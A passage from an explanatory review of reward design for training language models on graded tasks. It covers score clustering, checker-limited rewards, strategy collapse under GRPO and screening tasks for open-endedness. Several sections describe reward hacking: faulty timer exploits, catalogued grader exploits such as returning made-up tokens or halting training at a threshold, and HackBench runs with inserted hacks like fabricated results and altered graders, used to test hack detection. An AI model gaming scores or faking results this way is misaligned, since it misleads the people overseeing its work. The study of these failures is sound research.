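$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon)$$

The average of *D* and *S* is ½ at zero tolerance and peaks at 5/6 when *ε* = 2/3, where *D* is 7/9 and *S* is 8/9. A raw score cannot exceed this average. If quality has only two levels, a single threshold halfway between them gives every poor answer 0 and every good one 1, so *D*, *S* and their average all equal 1.

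The comparison favours the threshold because it assumes that the designer knows where to put it. The average is also a questionable target. A reward model that gives every response the same score has perfect specificity and no discriminative ability, so it averages ½, the same as a perfect ranker at zero tolerance. But the policy would learn nothing from it. When the errors are normally distributed, the ideal threshold still beats the raw score at every tolerance, but the margin can be as small as about 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero as the reward model becomes more accurate.

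### Merging scores that are nearly equal

In practice nobody knows the right thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of responses. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network several times while randomly switching off a few of its units. If the score changes a lot between runs, the reward model's uncertainty is probably high. The method has four steps.

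1. Score each response four times with 2 percent of the units switched off, and use the spread of the four scores as an estimate of the uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, treat the two scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Merge responses into clusters, starting with the most similar, so that every pair within a cluster exceeds a minimum probability *p**.
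4. Order the clusters by average score and replace each response's score with its cluster's rank.

For Skywork V1 they set Δ to 10 points and *p** to 0.8, after trying values on 13 handwritten prompts. Training took about 15 percent longer. If all the responses fall into one cluster, they get the same reward and zero advantage. The method therefore removes small gaps in the groups where normalisation would magnify them most, but normalisation still fully magnifies any gap that remains.

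In the Wimbledon table, merging makes Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh tie, as they should. But it also makes Cabal and Farah tie with the two wrong answers, although Cabal had previously outscored both.

The same trade-off appeared on a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers. With a tolerance of 10 percent of the spread in scores, clustering raised Skywork V1's specificity from 42 to 53 percent and lowered its discriminative ability from 99 to 97 percent. For another reward model, GRM, specificity rose from 41 to 79 percent and discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 percent. The average of the two measures improved for all four models tested. Accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, fell from 99 to 75 percent for Skywork V1 and from 83 to 35 percent for GRM.

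In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80 percent of the pairs, only one response followed the instructions. In the other 20 percent, the two were equally correct but one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse as they hedged increasingly. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept most of their accuracy. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well when only 10 percent of the pairs concerned hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

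They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model scored 47.2 before this training.

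| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had badly damaged the policy. Even with clustering, ArmoRM left the policy worse at mathematics than before training, so on this benchmark clustering mostly limited the damage. With Skywork V2, the score was lower with clustering both times. The 33.4 reflects one failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. The smaller drop, from 50.1 to 47.8, is larger than either setting's standard deviation, but the two ranges overlap, so it doesn't count as a clear difference. With three runs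 per setting and one base model, these results give more support for using clustering to protect against a poor reward model than for using it to improve on a good one.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a companion chatbot with a reward model that estimated the probability that a response was better than a reference answer. The reward model picked the preferred response in 98 percent of test pairs, but it was biased towards longer responses, and policies learned to write longer and longer replies. Replacing the probability with a simple verdict of better or not better gave better results and delayed this behaviour, though the researchers don't report that it prevented it. They suggest that a verdict is harder to exploit because making a winning response longer does not raise its reward. Their evidence for the effect is limited to training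 curves for this one task.

### Letting a pass-or-fail check limit the score

Where a reliable check exists, a designer can keep the fine score but restrict what it can change. Tao and colleagues first run a rule-based checker, then use the reward model only to rank responses that received the same verdict. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the response fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta z & \text{if the response passes} \end{cases}$$

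Here *z* runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score among responses with the same verdict to 1 for the highest. With *α* and *β* both set to 0.05, a failing response earns between −0.05 and 0.05 and a passing one between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failing response always earns less than a passing one, whatever their reward-model scores.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers and compared three rewards.

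| Reward | Accuracy, easily checked tests (%) | Accuracy, hard-to-check tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Hybrid | 62.0 | 66.3 |

When the checker could not verify the training problems, the hybrid's lead on the hard-to-check tests shrank to about two points. A plain weighted average of the two rewards did much worse than the hybrid. On one hard-to-check test, the best weighted average scored 61.4 percent, compared with 61.0 for the checker alone and 73.2 for the hybrid.

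Most of the improvement came from ranking the failures. In one version of the experiment, accuracy on the same test was 62.2 percent without graded rewards. Grading only the passing responses raised it to 65.2 percent, and grading only the failing ones raised it to 68.4 percent. This is good evidence for partial credit. Some of the failures may also have been right answers that the checker rejected.

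The narrow bands do not limit the reward model's influence when every response fails. The formula stretches even a tiny difference in scores to the full width of the band, and under standard GRPO the width then cancels, just as *λ* did. The reward model's scores alone determine which failures are reinforced, much as length did in Yu's experiment. The outcome probably differed because the reward model's scores were informative. In the median group, a response that passed the check outscored one that failed about 92 percent of the time, although in roughly one group in seven the scores were little better than chance. Small score differences between failures are therefore useful if they track progress towards a right answer, but a designer cannot tell from the size of the band whether they do.

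The hybrid depends on the checker because the bands preserve the checker's mistakes. For example, a right answer that the checker rejects can earn at most 0.05. Tao and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, where good checkers exist, and they do not claim that it works for open-ended writing.

### When quality really is continuous

Merging scores makes sense only if some responses are equal in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people can perceive only a limited number of differences between responses. That may be true of chat answers, but a kernel that runs in 1,900 microseconds is better than one that takes 2,000, whether or not anyone would notice. When quality is continuous, two responses almost never tie, so specificity has almost no ties to measure and nearly every merger discards a real difference.

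Merging close scores can stop progress altogether. Suppose a scorer merges run times that lie within 10 percent of each other, and the policy's kernels differ by at most 5 percent. Every group then ties, so training reinforces none of the faster kernels. Ten successive improvements of 5 percent would cut the run time by 40 percent, but the policy gets no higher score for the first. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that merging may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches.

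Measured run time still differs from true run time. If each timing has a random error of 1 percent and the true run times of two kernels differ by 0.2 percent, the faster kernel wins a single comparison only about 56 percent of the time. In a group of near-equal kernels, normalisation would give this almost random result full weight. If the true difference is 5 percent, the comparison is almost always right. A sensible tolerance therefore depends on the measurement error, which fits the suggestion by Skalse and colleagues to ignore very small reversals. A designer can also reduce the error by measuring more carefully. Averaging 100 timings of each kernel would raise the 56 percent to about 92 percent, whereas merging scores would not make the comparison more accurate.

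Repeated timing removes only random error. Neither it nor merging close scores into clusters corrects for a kernel that exploits the timer in the same way on every run. If such a kernel appears far faster than the rest, it lands in a top cluster of its own and receives the largest advantage in its group. A coarser score protects only against errors smaller than the differences it ignores.

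## How does one strategy come to dominate a scored task?

A strategy can dominate a scored task because it is the best way to do the work. The policy then does what the designer wanted, although it has little left to learn from the task. A strategy can also dominate because a weakness in the scoring lets the policy score well without doing the work. Training moves the policy towards the dominant strategy in the same way in both cases.

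### When one approach really is best

*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system that generates open-ended programming problems, defines a strategy as the core idea that a class of solutions shares, whatever the details of the code. It argues that an open-ended problem becomes effectively closed-ended if one strategy dominates. For example, a simple greedy algorithm always finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, so there is no reason to try anything else. But if each point may have only a few links, no known algorithm solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time, so different approximations can compete.

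It is hard to predict whether one strategy will dominate a new task. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) built 210 research tasks from published papers, each with a working starting solution and a graded score. Human experts rated 90 of the tasks on nine qualities, from 1 to 5. The lowest average, 3.09, was for whether improvement takes several independent ideas. A panel of three AI judges gave this quality 3.98, perhaps partly because only the experts saw how well models had scored. One expert gave a task the lowest rating because a search method supplied with it covered about 69 percent of the distance from the starting score to the target in roughly five minutes of processor time.

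Wang and colleagues also had four models work on 120 of the tasks in three successive sessions. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the target scores 1, Claude Opus 5's median score was 0.75 after one session and 0.80 after three. The other two stronger models also made most of their progress in the first session. One good idea may have left little room for improvement on many of the tasks, but Wang and colleagues point out that the models may instead have been poor at finding alternatives.

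### Baselines, targets and clipping

A strategy's lead over other strategies also depends on how the designer turns a measurement into a reward. Suppose the task is to reduce a program's running time from 100 seconds to a target of 50. One response actually reduces it to 60 seconds. Another triggers a fault that makes the timer report 0.001 seconds, and the validity checks miss it.

For a baseline *b*, a target *t* and a measurement *m* that should go down, the formulas in *RSI-Forge* and *FrontierSmith* are

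$$ R_{\text{RSI}} = \frac{b-m}{b-t}, \qquad R_{\text{FS}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{b-m}{\max(m,b)}\right)$$

*K2-Horizon* uses the same fraction as *RSI-Forge* but clips it to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues used their score to compare models and did not train on it. *FrontierSmith* has no target and divides the improvement by the larger of the two values. The table also includes the raw speed-up, *b*/*m*, for comparison. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages when the group also contains honest responses of 70 and 80 seconds.

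| Formula | Score, honest 60 s | Score, faulty 0.001 s | Advantage, honest 60 s | Advantage, faulty 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| *RSI-Forge* | 0.80 | 2.00 | −0.24 | +1.69 |
| *FrontierSmith* | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.24 | +1.69 |
| Raw speed-up | 1.67 | 100,000 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The response with the faulty timing scores highest under every formula. Clipping reduces its lead enough that the best honest response, at 60 seconds, still gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces some honest progress along with the exploit. Under the other formulas, training discourages the 60-second response. With the raw speed-up, all three honest responses get an advantage of about −0.58, so training hardly distinguishes 60 seconds from 80.

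*RSI-Forge* and *FrontierSmith* give the same advantages here because *RSI-Forge*'s score is exactly twice *FrontierSmith*'s, and GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. Scale does matter if the designer trains on the scores directly with a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the faulty response against the honest one by about 7 under *K2-Horizon*'s formula, 400 under *FrontierSmith*'s and 163,000 under *RSI-Forge*'s.

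The unit of measurement can also change the scores. If the designer measures runs per hour instead of seconds, the baseline is 36, the target is 72, and the honest response reaches 60. The faulty timing implies 3.6 million runs per hour. *RSI-Forge*'s formula now gives the honest response 0.67 and the faulty one 99,999. The faulty score can grow this large because a rate has no upper limit, whereas a time cannot fall below zero. *FrontierSmith*'s scores do not change.

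A weak baseline encourages the most obvious fix. He et al. write that even a random valid solution will do as a baseline, and some baselines in *K2-Horizon* are deliberately simplified. Suppose the original program takes 1,000 seconds, and removing one glaring inefficiency cuts that to 100. With a target of 50 seconds, that fix alone scores 0.95, and the harder work of reaching 60 seconds adds only 0.04. In a group with times of 1,000, 100, 100 and 60 seconds, the two responses with only the obvious fix get an advantage of +0.54, and the best response gets +0.64. Once every response includes the fix, group normalisation magnifies the remaining differences, but by then the policy may have stopped sampling other approaches.

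A strong baseline can leave the policy with no signal to learn from. *K2-Horizon* and *FrontierSmith* give 0 to anything slower than the baseline, so an attempt that is slightly slower scores the same as one that is much slower. Allowing negative scores, however, can favor doing nothing. Under *RSI-Forge*'s formula, an attempt that slows the program to 120 seconds scores −0.4, while an unchanged program scores 0. If most attempts in a group slow the program, training reinforces leaving it unchanged.

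Clipping scores at an easy target encourages the policy to stop improving once it reaches the target. If the target is 90 seconds, then times of 90 seconds, 60 seconds and a faulty 0.001 seconds all score 1. The exploit no longer outscores legitimate solutions that meet the target, but legitimate improvements beyond 90 seconds also earn nothing extra. A more demanding target preserves the incentive to improve but leaves more room for a faulty measurement to outscore legitimate work.

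The K2 Team checks that a reference solution earns a high reward, which shows that a solver can get close to the target. Targets in *RSI-Forge* may instead come from a theoretical limit, or from a solution that uses information hidden from the solver. One task is to estimate the weather from partial observations. The starting solution has an error of 1.786, and the target is 1.156. An independent reimplementation of the source paper's method reaches 1.390, for a score of 0.63. A faulty evaluator that reported zero error would give a score of 2.83. Clipping would reduce that to 1, which is still well above the 0.63 for the paper's method.

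### How training concentrates on the winner

Suppose a policy uses strategies A and B equally often, and A always scores slightly higher. In a large group, GRPO gives A's responses an advantage at least 2 higher than B's, however small the gap in scores. If each update multiplies a response's probability by *e* to the power of 0.1 times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the odds of A against B grow by at least 22 percent with each update. After 20 updates, A accounts for at least 98 percent of responses.

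By then, about 85 percent of groups of eight contain no example of B. If the responses in one of these groups all score the same, perhaps because they have all reached the clipping limit, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If their scores differ, training refines A. Either way, the policy rarely samples B and has little chance to improve it. This is a loss if A can never get past 0.80 while B, now at 0.79, could have reached 0.95 with more training.

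He et al. argue that GRPO gets a stronger training signal from varied strategies with clearly different rewards than from repeated samples of one heuristic. The policy therefore learns less from a task once it has settled on one strategy, even if better solutions exist.

When rewards are pass-or-fail and two strategies succeed equally often, chance can decide which one dominates. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study this setting in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a set of responses that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together, and found that these sets matched recognisable solution methods on mathematics problems. They prove that GRPO and two of its variants soon place nearly all the probability for a prompt on a single strategy. The result holds with high probability, under conditions on the learning rate and response length, for as long as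 accuracy on test problems stays strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose and then dropped abruptly. This happened in two model families and with five training methods, two of which penalized drift from the original policy. They show that such a penalty cannot prevent the policy from concentrating on one strategy when the reward gap between the top two strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. With graded scores, the scoring formula sets that gap, so a penalty that restrains an exploit when its score is clipped may do little when the score is not clipped.

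They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of strategies, arguing that a model needs a minimum number of them to solve varied problems. As evidence, they report that a training method designed to keep several strategies in use improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over their baselines. That method also gives the model suggested approaches to each problem during training, so the improvement may not come entirely from the balance between strategies.

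### Measuring the loss of diversity

The most common measure of diversity is entropy, or how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The K2 Team saw entropy collapse when it trained its smallest model on mathematics, so it alternated mathematics with coding. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such collapses as a recurring limitation of training on automatically checked answers.

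Entropy is an imperfect measure of whether one strategy is coming to dominate, because it also falls when a policy merely learns to avoid mistakes. High entropy is not always useful either. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), which used pass-or-fail rewards, entropy generally fell under standard GRPO and rose sharply under several methods designed to increase diversity, but the methods with the highest entropy did not produce the best reasoning.

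*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore counts strategies only among correct responses with valid reasoning. If *q*(*z*) is the share of those responses that use strategy *z*, the effective number of strategies is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)\right)$$

Four equally common strategies give an effective number of 4. If one grows to 97 percent and the others shrink to 1 percent each, the number falls to about 1.2, even though all four still exist. Turning failures into successes does not lower the number unless it also changes the mix of successful strategies. By this standard, a policy collapses only when its mix of correct solutions narrows, and a lower failure rate counts as learning.

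The replay study also sampled eight responses per problem and compared only the correct ones. GRPO's were generally less varied than those from the study's own method, which reuses stored responses during training. This is better evidence of lost strategies than a fall in entropy, although the comparison is between two trained policies.

Repeated sampling can reveal what a policy lost during training. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A strategy that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. If training makes the strategy so rare that only 0.01 percent of attempts succeed, the probability drops to about 2.5 percent.

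*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used this test to follow individual problems during training with pass-or-fail rewards. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. A larger number that it had been able to solve stopped being solvable. The paper argues that most updates come too late to make new problems solvable but continue to narrow the policy.

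These studies mostly concern tasks with a correct answer, where losing one strategy may do little harm if another still works. The loss could do more harm on an open-ended task, where the abandoned strategy might eventually have achieved the best score. Direct measurements for graded scores are still lacking.

### Degenerate strategies in HackBench

Many degenerate strategies exploit something the score leaves out. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) catalogue examples from machine-learning research tasks. They audited the graders of tasks from two existing collections, ResearchGym and AutoLab, for ways to score well without making the intended progress.

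| Intended task | Exploit | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model that matches images and captions to unfamiliar queries | Submit the original model as the "adapted" one | The score measures matching, and the original already beats published baselines |
| Train a language model to predict text as well as possible within a compute budget | Freeze layers or stop training just inside the threshold | The reward stops rising at a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18 |
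| Predict the next ten frames of a video of moving digits | Predict nearly black frames | The score penalises a digit in the wrong place more than a missing one |
| Serve requests to a language model faster | Return made-up tokens | The score covers speed but not the quality of the answers |
| Improve how a learning agent reuses its experience in simulated movement tasks | Make the simulated hopper stand still | Staying upright earns about 1,000 points per episode |
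| Teach an image generator a new concept from 15 pictures | Produce near-copies of the pictures | Three-quarters of the score is similarity to their average |

The video exploit works because squared error counts a misplaced digit twice. If a digit covers 100 white pixels on a black background, a black frame gets those 100 pixels wrong, while a perfectly drawn digit that doesn't overlap the real one gets 200 wrong. An averaged prediction therefore scores better than a genuine but slightly inaccurate one. One of the runs that Li and colleagues collected saved a model called ZeroPredictor.

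The unchanged model wins because the published baselines are weaker than the starting point. Stopping at a perplexity of 18 is advantageous because further training uses compute without raising the reward. Li and colleagues also report that, in a contest to train a small language model quickly, the evaluator METR saw agents halt training as soon as they reached the target loss. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation.

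As that case suggests, whether a dominant strategy is legitimate or degenerate depends on what the designer wanted. Another task in the catalogue is to teach an image classifier new classes without making it forget old ones. An agent can freeze a pretrained model and compare each image's features with the average for each class. This matches a published method's accuracy, but the network isn't trained on the new classes, so it can't forget the old ones. That might satisfy someone who only needs a classifier, but a researcher would learn nothing about forgetting from it.

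The catalogue shows what the graders would reward, but most of its entries do not record what agents did. To study agents' behaviour, Li and colleagues built HackBench, a set of 169 agent runs on 13 tasks: five from ResearchGym, seven from AutoLab and one on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did the research through a command line. The AutoLab tasks scored the models or code the agents produced. Four of the ResearchGym tasks returned only a placeholder reward during these runs, and the weak-label task always returned zero, so HackBench provides little evidence about how agents respond to a graded reward.

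In early trials, the agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and when they did, the cheating took only a few forms. Li and colleagues therefore combined 41 runs containing naturally occurring hacks with 128 runs into which GLM-5.2 had inserted hacks, editing the later output in each to match. Two other models audited the results, and people decided the cases where the two audits differed.

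The inserted hacks are drawn from a list of eight types. Six of these, such as fabricating results, altering the grader or leaving out unfavourable outcomes, can occur on almost any task. The other two, overfitting to known properties of the test data and exploiting what the score measures, depend on the task.

Li and colleagues then asked eight models to read each full run and identify the commands that made up the hack. The median run had more than a million characters of text and 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. They graded the answers by F₁, which combines the share of flagged commands that were part of a hack with the share of hacking commands that the model found. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 65 out of 100, followed by Muse Wonder with 61. The other six scored between 32 and 53. In an average run, Claude Opus 5 found 73 percent of the hacking commands,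 and 70 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so these figures do not show how often a model would accuse an agent that did not hack.

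## How can a task be checked for open-endedness before training?

Training runs are expensive, so it helps to check beforehand whether a task leaves room for several competing strategies. Experts can review each task by hand, as they did for FrontierCS. A designer can also sample solutions from a language model and estimate how often their core ideas differ, as He and colleagues do in FrontierSmith. Both checks can remove some unsuitable tasks, but a single strategy may still take over during training.

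### Expert review in FrontierCS

Mang and colleagues define an open-ended problem by three conditions:

1. Nobody has a practical way to compute the best solution for every instance.
2. A program can check any solution and give it a graded score, with the same result each time.
3. A generator can produce new instances at different levels of difficulty.

The third condition guards against overfitting. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a search with access to fixed test cases may fit those cases instead of the task, and its score would then overstate how well its programs handle new instances.

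None of the three conditions requires several strategies to be competitive, so the reviewers check that separately. Most of the algorithmic problems began as programming-contest problems with a single best answer. Experts at the level of world finalists in university programming propose open-ended versions, and other experts judge whether each proposal allows several viable solutions and whether its scoring separates good ones from bad. Once someone has built the task, another expert confirms that no optimal or nearly optimal solution is known, that the score reflects progress, that the human reference solution clearly beats the best model's, and that the evaluator and test data are sound.

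*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) applies a more specific test to 113 mostly unsolved mathematics problems, most of them with pass-or-fail checks. AI agents compiled a long list of candidates, and experts narrowed it down, leaving out the kinds of problem that a standard algorithm such as gradient descent can solve. This checks directly for a dominant strategy, but only among methods the reviewers already know.

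Reviewers can miss a better method. Sakana AI reports that its agent won a heuristic programming contest against 804 people, using an algorithm that beat the one the problem setters had in mind. Reviewers can also leave a relevant property out of the score. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, describes a task in which agents design a circuit that decides which network packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5's circuit scored highest because it was fast, although it was the largest of the circuits that passed. Training a policy on that score would not reward it for keeping its circuits small.

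One of the original FrontierCS tasks is poker against an opponent with a fixed rule for when to call. A simple human strategy is to bet everything whenever the estimated chance of winning exceeds 75 percent. This scores 54 out of 100, compared with 25 for GPT-5. Exploiting the opponent's rule is legitimate here, but a policy trained on the task might learn to beat this opponent and little else about poker.

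### How long the room for improvement lasts

Whether a task meets the requirement that the human reference beat the best model depends on which models exist at the time. In December 2025, the human expert's 87 percent on the block-packing task was far ahead of GPT-5's 47 percent. By April 2026, *CORAL* (2026) had reached 89.4 percent with four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and searching the web.

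*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) lists a packing program that scores 91.89, but papers score this task on different scales. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) averages the share of the rectangle filled across 70 hidden cases, while *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the ratio to a reference solution.

The best model's score on the whole benchmark has also risen. Scores run from 0 for a trivial baseline to 100 for the expert reference or a known limit. In December 2025, the best model averaged 29.37 on 107 algorithmic problems, and human experts averaged 95.41. In late January 2026, when the set had grown to 172 problems, Mang and colleagues listed 33.12 for the best model and 86.99 for humans.

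Those models had a single attempt and could not run their code. In November 2026, Ai and colleagues reported a new best result on 30 of the problems with a system in which the model GLM-5.2 proposes up to 50 programs per problem. The repeated attempts and the smaller set of problems make this result hard to compare with the earlier scores. In October 2026, *FrontierCS 2* still placed agents below the top human experts on the original benchmark. It also introduced 48 tasks in which agents try to outdo the code published with a research paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on every measure in 58 percent of its runs.

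Designers can restore some room for improvement by tightening time limits, generating harder instances or finding a better reference solution. They can also set the reference solution's score below the maximum from the start. In a square-packing task, Mang and colleagues give the best human solution 95 points, so a tighter packing can still earn more.

### Turning closed problems into open-ended ones

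Reviewing tasks by hand limits how many there can be. FrontierCS has 240 problems. ALE-Bench, a similar benchmark, has 40, all from past heuristic programming contests, according to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page. He and colleagues therefore start from ordinary contest problems, which are plentiful, and have a language model rewrite them. The model first identifies a problem's goal and its permitted inputs and outputs, then changes one or more of these.

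| Change | Closed problem | Open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of "this or that" conditions | Find a choice that satisfies them with as few true values as possible |
| Restricted outputs | Find the cheapest set of links that connects every point | Do the same with a limit on the number of links at each point |
| More general inputs | In a network whose points form two groups, with links only between the groups, find the largest set of points with no links among them | Do the same in any network |

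Fast algorithms solve all three closed problems exactly. The open-ended versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time, but a program can still check and score any proposed solution. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so one familiar heuristic may still dominate the task if it comes close to the optimum on the instances that the test generator produces.

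One of the resulting tasks asks for a short program that builds a list of target strings. The program can create a string of up to eight letters or join two strings it already has. Its length is the number of commands plus letters typed. For the targets "haha", "ahaha" and "hahahaha", a program can create "ha" and "a", then build each target with one join, for a length of 8. The baseline, which creates each target separately, has a length of 20.

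The score is the baseline cost divided by the program's cost, up to a maximum of 2. The program that costs 8 would score 2.5 without the limit, but it gets 2, the same as a program that costs 10. On tests with this much repetition, training would stop rewarding better compression early. FrontierSmith's filters don't check for this directly, although a task on which every solution reached the limit would show no spread in scores.

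Some rewritten problems are not open-ended, so GPT-5.4 screens them. It keeps a problem only if the objective has no known optimum, several distinct strategies seem plausible, and a score could rank solutions meaningfully. In a test by He and colleagues, the screen wrongly kept 9 of 100 closed contest problems and wrongly rejected 19 of 100 FrontierCS problems. It may wrongly keep a larger share of failed rewrites, because these are likely to be worded as optimisation problems, whereas ordinary contest problems ask for an exact answer and so are easy to recognise as closed.

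### Two estimates of idea divergence

A model can find several strategies plausible without ever using more than one of them. The next filter therefore looks at actual solutions. The idea divergence of a task is the probability that two independently sampled solutions, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, use different core strategies:

$$d = P\big(\text{strategy}(s_i) \neq \text{strategy}(s_j)\big)$$

The first estimate is the share of solution pairs that a judge model labels as using different strategies. Suppose that of six solutions, three build an answer greedily, two start from a random answer and improve it, and one splits the problem into parts. Of the 15 possible pairs, 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 11 use different strategies, so the estimated divergence is 11/15, or about 0.73.

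The second estimate requires tests and a verifier, so it comes later. If *q*ᵢₖ is the score of solution *i* on test *k*, and there are *n* solutions and *m* tests, it is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (q_{ik}-q_{jk})^2}$$

This estimate is the average distance between the solutions' lists of scores. It can detect differences that don't show up in an overall score. If one program scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two tests and another scores 0.2 and 0.8, both average 0.5, but the distance between them is 0.6. Unlike the first estimate, it is not a probability.

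Each round of the main experiment began with 1,000 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten solutions for each candidate that survived the screening. The best 100 candidates were selected using the judge's estimate, and the score-based estimate was meant to narrow these to 50. Four rounds produced 200 tasks, and each round's tasks joined the pool of starting problems for the next.

He and colleagues also checked whether divergence separates open-ended tasks from closed ones, using ten tasks from each of four sources.

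| Source | Judge's estimate | Score-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| FrontierSmith | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| ALE-Bench | about 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Closed contest problems | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The judge's estimate clearly separates the closed problems from the others. The result for FrontierSmith's tasks is weak evidence, because the system had already selected them for high divergence. The results for FrontierCS and ALE-Bench are more informative, because people chose those tasks without using this measure. The score-based estimate separates FrontierCS from the closed problems by only 0.03, a small difference to rely on with ten tasks from each source.

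A divergence of 0.4 also means that one strategy is much more common than the others. The estimated divergence is 0.38 if eight of ten solutions share a strategy and the other two each use a different one, and 0.47 if seven share one strategy and three share another. So on a typical open-ended task in this comparison, most of the sampled solutions may already share one core idea before training starts.

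### Building the tests and the verifier together

The 100 candidates with the highest divergence still need tests and a scoring program. One agent writes programs that generate test inputs of different sizes and structures. It also sees the sampled solutions, so it can design inputs that make particular strategies fail. A second agent writes the verifier, which usually scores each solution by its improvement over a baseline.

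Each agent uses the other's work to check its own. If a sampled solution crashes on an input or produces unreadable output, the test agent treats the input as faulty and revises it. If the solutions' scores fall in a narrow range or don't match the solutions' relative quality, the verifier agent revises the scoring. The system drops a candidate if the two agents do not agree within a fixed number of rounds.

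He and colleagues report that 10 percent of the candidates entering this stage passed. That is hard to reconcile with their settings, in which 100 candidates entered each round and 50 tasks came out. If only ten had passed, there would have been no need for the score-based estimate to narrow them down.

The rule about crashes can make the tests easier. If a solution crashes because of a bug that only a difficult input reveals, revising the input hides the bug. The rule about narrow bands is more troubling, because scores should also be similar when every solution uses one dominant strategy. In that case, the verifier agent may adjust the scoring until the scores spread out, and the score-based estimate will count the spread as diversity.

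Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the solutions, the tests and the verifiers, so all three may share blind spots. The cross-checks use genuine attempts at the task, and no step tests the verifier with programs designed to cheat it.

### Does training on the selected tasks help?

He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on the 200 tasks using GRPO for 100 steps, with eight responses per group. They then tested the models on the 172 algorithmic problems in FrontierCS, scored from 0 to 100, and on ten ALE-Bench tasks, scored with a rating similar to chess's Elo system. The table gives the average over five attempts per problem.

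| Training data | 9B, FrontierCS | 9B, ALE-Bench | 27B, FrontierCS | 27B, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 327 | 7.70 | 353 |
| FrontierSmith, 200 tasks | 10.62 | 634 | 19.82 | 662 |
| FrontierSmith without filters, 200 tasks | 8.57 | 564 | – | – |
| FrontierCS, 172 tasks | 11.17 | 558 | 13.98 | 544 |
| ALE-Bench, 40 tasks | 10.64 | 657 | – | – |
| Closed contest problems, 200 tasks | 5.38 | 397 | 11.20 | 529 |
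| FrontierCS with random rewards | 3.04 | 377 | – | – |

Training on FrontierSmith's tasks raised the smaller model's scores by 8.82 points on FrontierCS and 306 on ALE-Bench, and the larger model's by 12.12 and 309. On FrontierCS, the smaller model did almost as well as one trained on that benchmark's own problems, and the larger model did better.

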